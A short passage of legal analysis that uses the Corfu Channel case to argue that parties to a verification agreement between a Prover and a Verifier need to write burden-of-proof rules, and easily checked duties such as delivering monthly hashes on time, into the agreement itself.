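In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice refused to shift the burden of proof merely because one state controlled the territory. The parties therefore could not count on a tribunal to adopt the proposed rule that the Prover must prove when a key was stolen. They would have to write that rule into the agreement and give some tribunal jurisdiction, since the Court can decide a dispute only between states that have consented.

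They could also include duties that are easier to check than an accusation of forgery, such as keeping the inspectors' seals intact, delivering each month's hashes on time and reporting any suspected key theft. If a hash failed to arrive, the Verifier could prove a breach from its own files, without showing what the Prover had done inside the data center.
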